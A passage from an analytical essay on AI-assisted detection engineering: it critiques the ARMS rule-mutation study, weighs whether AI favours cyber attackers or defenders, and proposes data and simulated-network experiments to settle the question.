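The gap between ARMS and plain GPT-4o is smaller than it looks. GPT-4o returned the original rule unchanged in 32 cases, and 84% of the 61 rules it changed were valid. The main advantage of ARMS is finding about three times as many valid variants. With Lily, 4.5% of the rules failed to convert into SIEM queries, contrary to the claim in the paper's conclusion that all of them converted.

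The researchers then attacked a Windows 10 machine with Caldera, MITRE's free attack-simulation software, and checked whether the rules fired. Between 49 and 55 of the ARMS rules applied to that machine, and at least 94.1% of them fired. Of the 15 plain GPT-4o rules that applied, 13 fired. These results are encouraging, but ARMS had built its rules from Atomic Red Team commands, which the simulated attacks probably resembled. Commands that an attacker wrote independently would be a harder test.

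The filter for the company's systems worked well. It cut ARMS's output from 232 rules to 168, and about 163 were relevant to the company with or without it, so it apparently removed nothing useful.

The paper does not measure false positives, a serious omission for a system that multiplies rules. ARMS turned 50 rules into at least 168, more than three for each original. If the company with 1,000 rules ran ARMS on all of them, and every new rule met the budget of one false alert every four days, the new rules would still add 140 hours of work a day for analysts who have 40 hours a day between them.

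Some variants are also not real substitutes. In one of the paper's examples, ARMS starts from a rule about listing user accounts and proposes rules about listing running programs and user groups. All three belong to the tactic of exploring a network, but an intruder who needs account names cannot get them from a list of programs. Ordinary software and administrators list running programs constantly, so a rule for that would raise many false alarms.

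ARMS does not address small changes either. If an intruder adds a space to the `at` command, a rule for a different scheduler will not match it. ARMS also cannot produce a variant for a technique that has no Atomic Red Team test. The researchers acknowledge that it leaves out new tools and unknown flaws. They advise against running it unsupervised at first and suggest that engineers review its lowest-confidence mutations.

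An agent that writes one rule for each variant will probably fall behind, because an attacker can make a variant with almost no effort, while each rule takes the defender time to test and adds false alerts. If a team uses the variants' commands as test attacks, it needs a new rule only when no existing rule fires.

### Why attackers may gain more

In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argues that AI favours attackers. As Martin (2026) summarises it in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, automated systems work well when success has a clear sign, such as malware contacting its owner, and defence often has no such sign. Defenders also act on the live systems they protect, where a mistaken firewall rule can stop the business as thoroughly as an attack, so somebody has to weigh each action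 and take responsibility for it.

In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, Heaton (2026) says defenders are held back by having to get money to replace an old server, find a time to install updates, and win approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break. Writing detection rules faster does not solve any of these problems.

The argument is strong for blocking rules and software updates, but weaker for alert-only rules, which are a large part of detection engineering. Chismon suggests judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An alert-only rule in a SIEM does well on nearly all of these, since its worst normal effect is wasted time and a team can switch it off in seconds. The team can also replay an attack to check whether the rule raises an alert, but it can only estimate how many false alarms the rule will raise,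 using past records and a silent run.

Chismon's account also has to explain why attackers with such an advantage have not done more damage. One possible reason is that the rise the NCSC reported began only in September. Another is that failed attempts do carry a risk for attackers, because each one leaves records that a defender could find. That risk depends on whether anyone is reading the alerts. At the supercomputing centre, an attacker's early scans were lost among 25,000 alerts a day, so the risk was close to zero.

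### What defenders have that attackers lack

Defenders have an advantage because they can see their own systems. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an opinion piece, argues that agents with deep knowledge of a company's software can find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. A defender's agent can likewise check a draft rule against months of real records, while an intruder's agent starts with almost no idea of what is normal on the network and has to explore, which is itself unusual activity. This advantage exists only if the company collects the right logs and lets the agent read them.

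Defenders can also share intelligence, and Britain's Cyber Shield plan would give organisations more of it, along with approved AI tools, according to teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence*. Computer Weekly reports that the plan is for attacking and defending agents to work in pairs to find weaknesses and protect against them.

In the delay model, if the first victim noticed the attack and shared the details within a day, others could draft, approve and release a rule by about day 2. In a 30-day campaign, 93% of victims would be attacked after that, compared with 63% when the team waits for a report and drafts the rule with an agent. Sharing saves more than twice as much time as fast drafting does. But the 181-day average suggests that most first victims do not notice an attack within a day.

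Fast sharing also leaves less time for checking, which makes it easier to slip in a fabricated report, and attackers can more easily obtain a widely shared rule. Sharing only among known members reduces both problems but leaves out the small organisations that need the help most.

### Data that would decide it

A company that keeps its rules in a version control system already has each rule's drafting, approval and release dates. If it also recorded the dates of the first known attack and the report, it could check whether the wait for a report takes two-thirds of the time, as in the invented example, or whether slow drafting matters more.

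Security vendors with thousands of customers could count how many organisations a campaign hit before and after a rule went live, and how many of the later attacks triggered the rule. If campaigns hit most of their victims in the first week, a faster rule writer is worth little, and money would be better spent on general rules for known behaviour.

Researchers could also measure how long a public rule stays useful. Sigma's repository dates each rule and malware archives date each sample, so researchers could run the samples on test machines and see whether a rule catches fewer new samples of the same malware after its publication than before. A sharp drop could mean that attackers read the rules, but malware changes for other reasons too, so the comparison should include private rules of the same age.

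The most direct test would put defenders into a simulated network like Zero Energy. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in the next version, which will help show how long the break-in takes. It could also run the same model against the network with only public rules, and again with rules an agent had written and tested for that network. A SOC or triage agent would read the alerts in both cases. The score should include false alerts, because a defence that cuts off every user would also stop the attacker. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 12 runs of each kind would cost about $4,000 in model fees for the attacker. Those runs would be enough to detect a fall from 12 successful attacks to 6, but not from 12 to 9.
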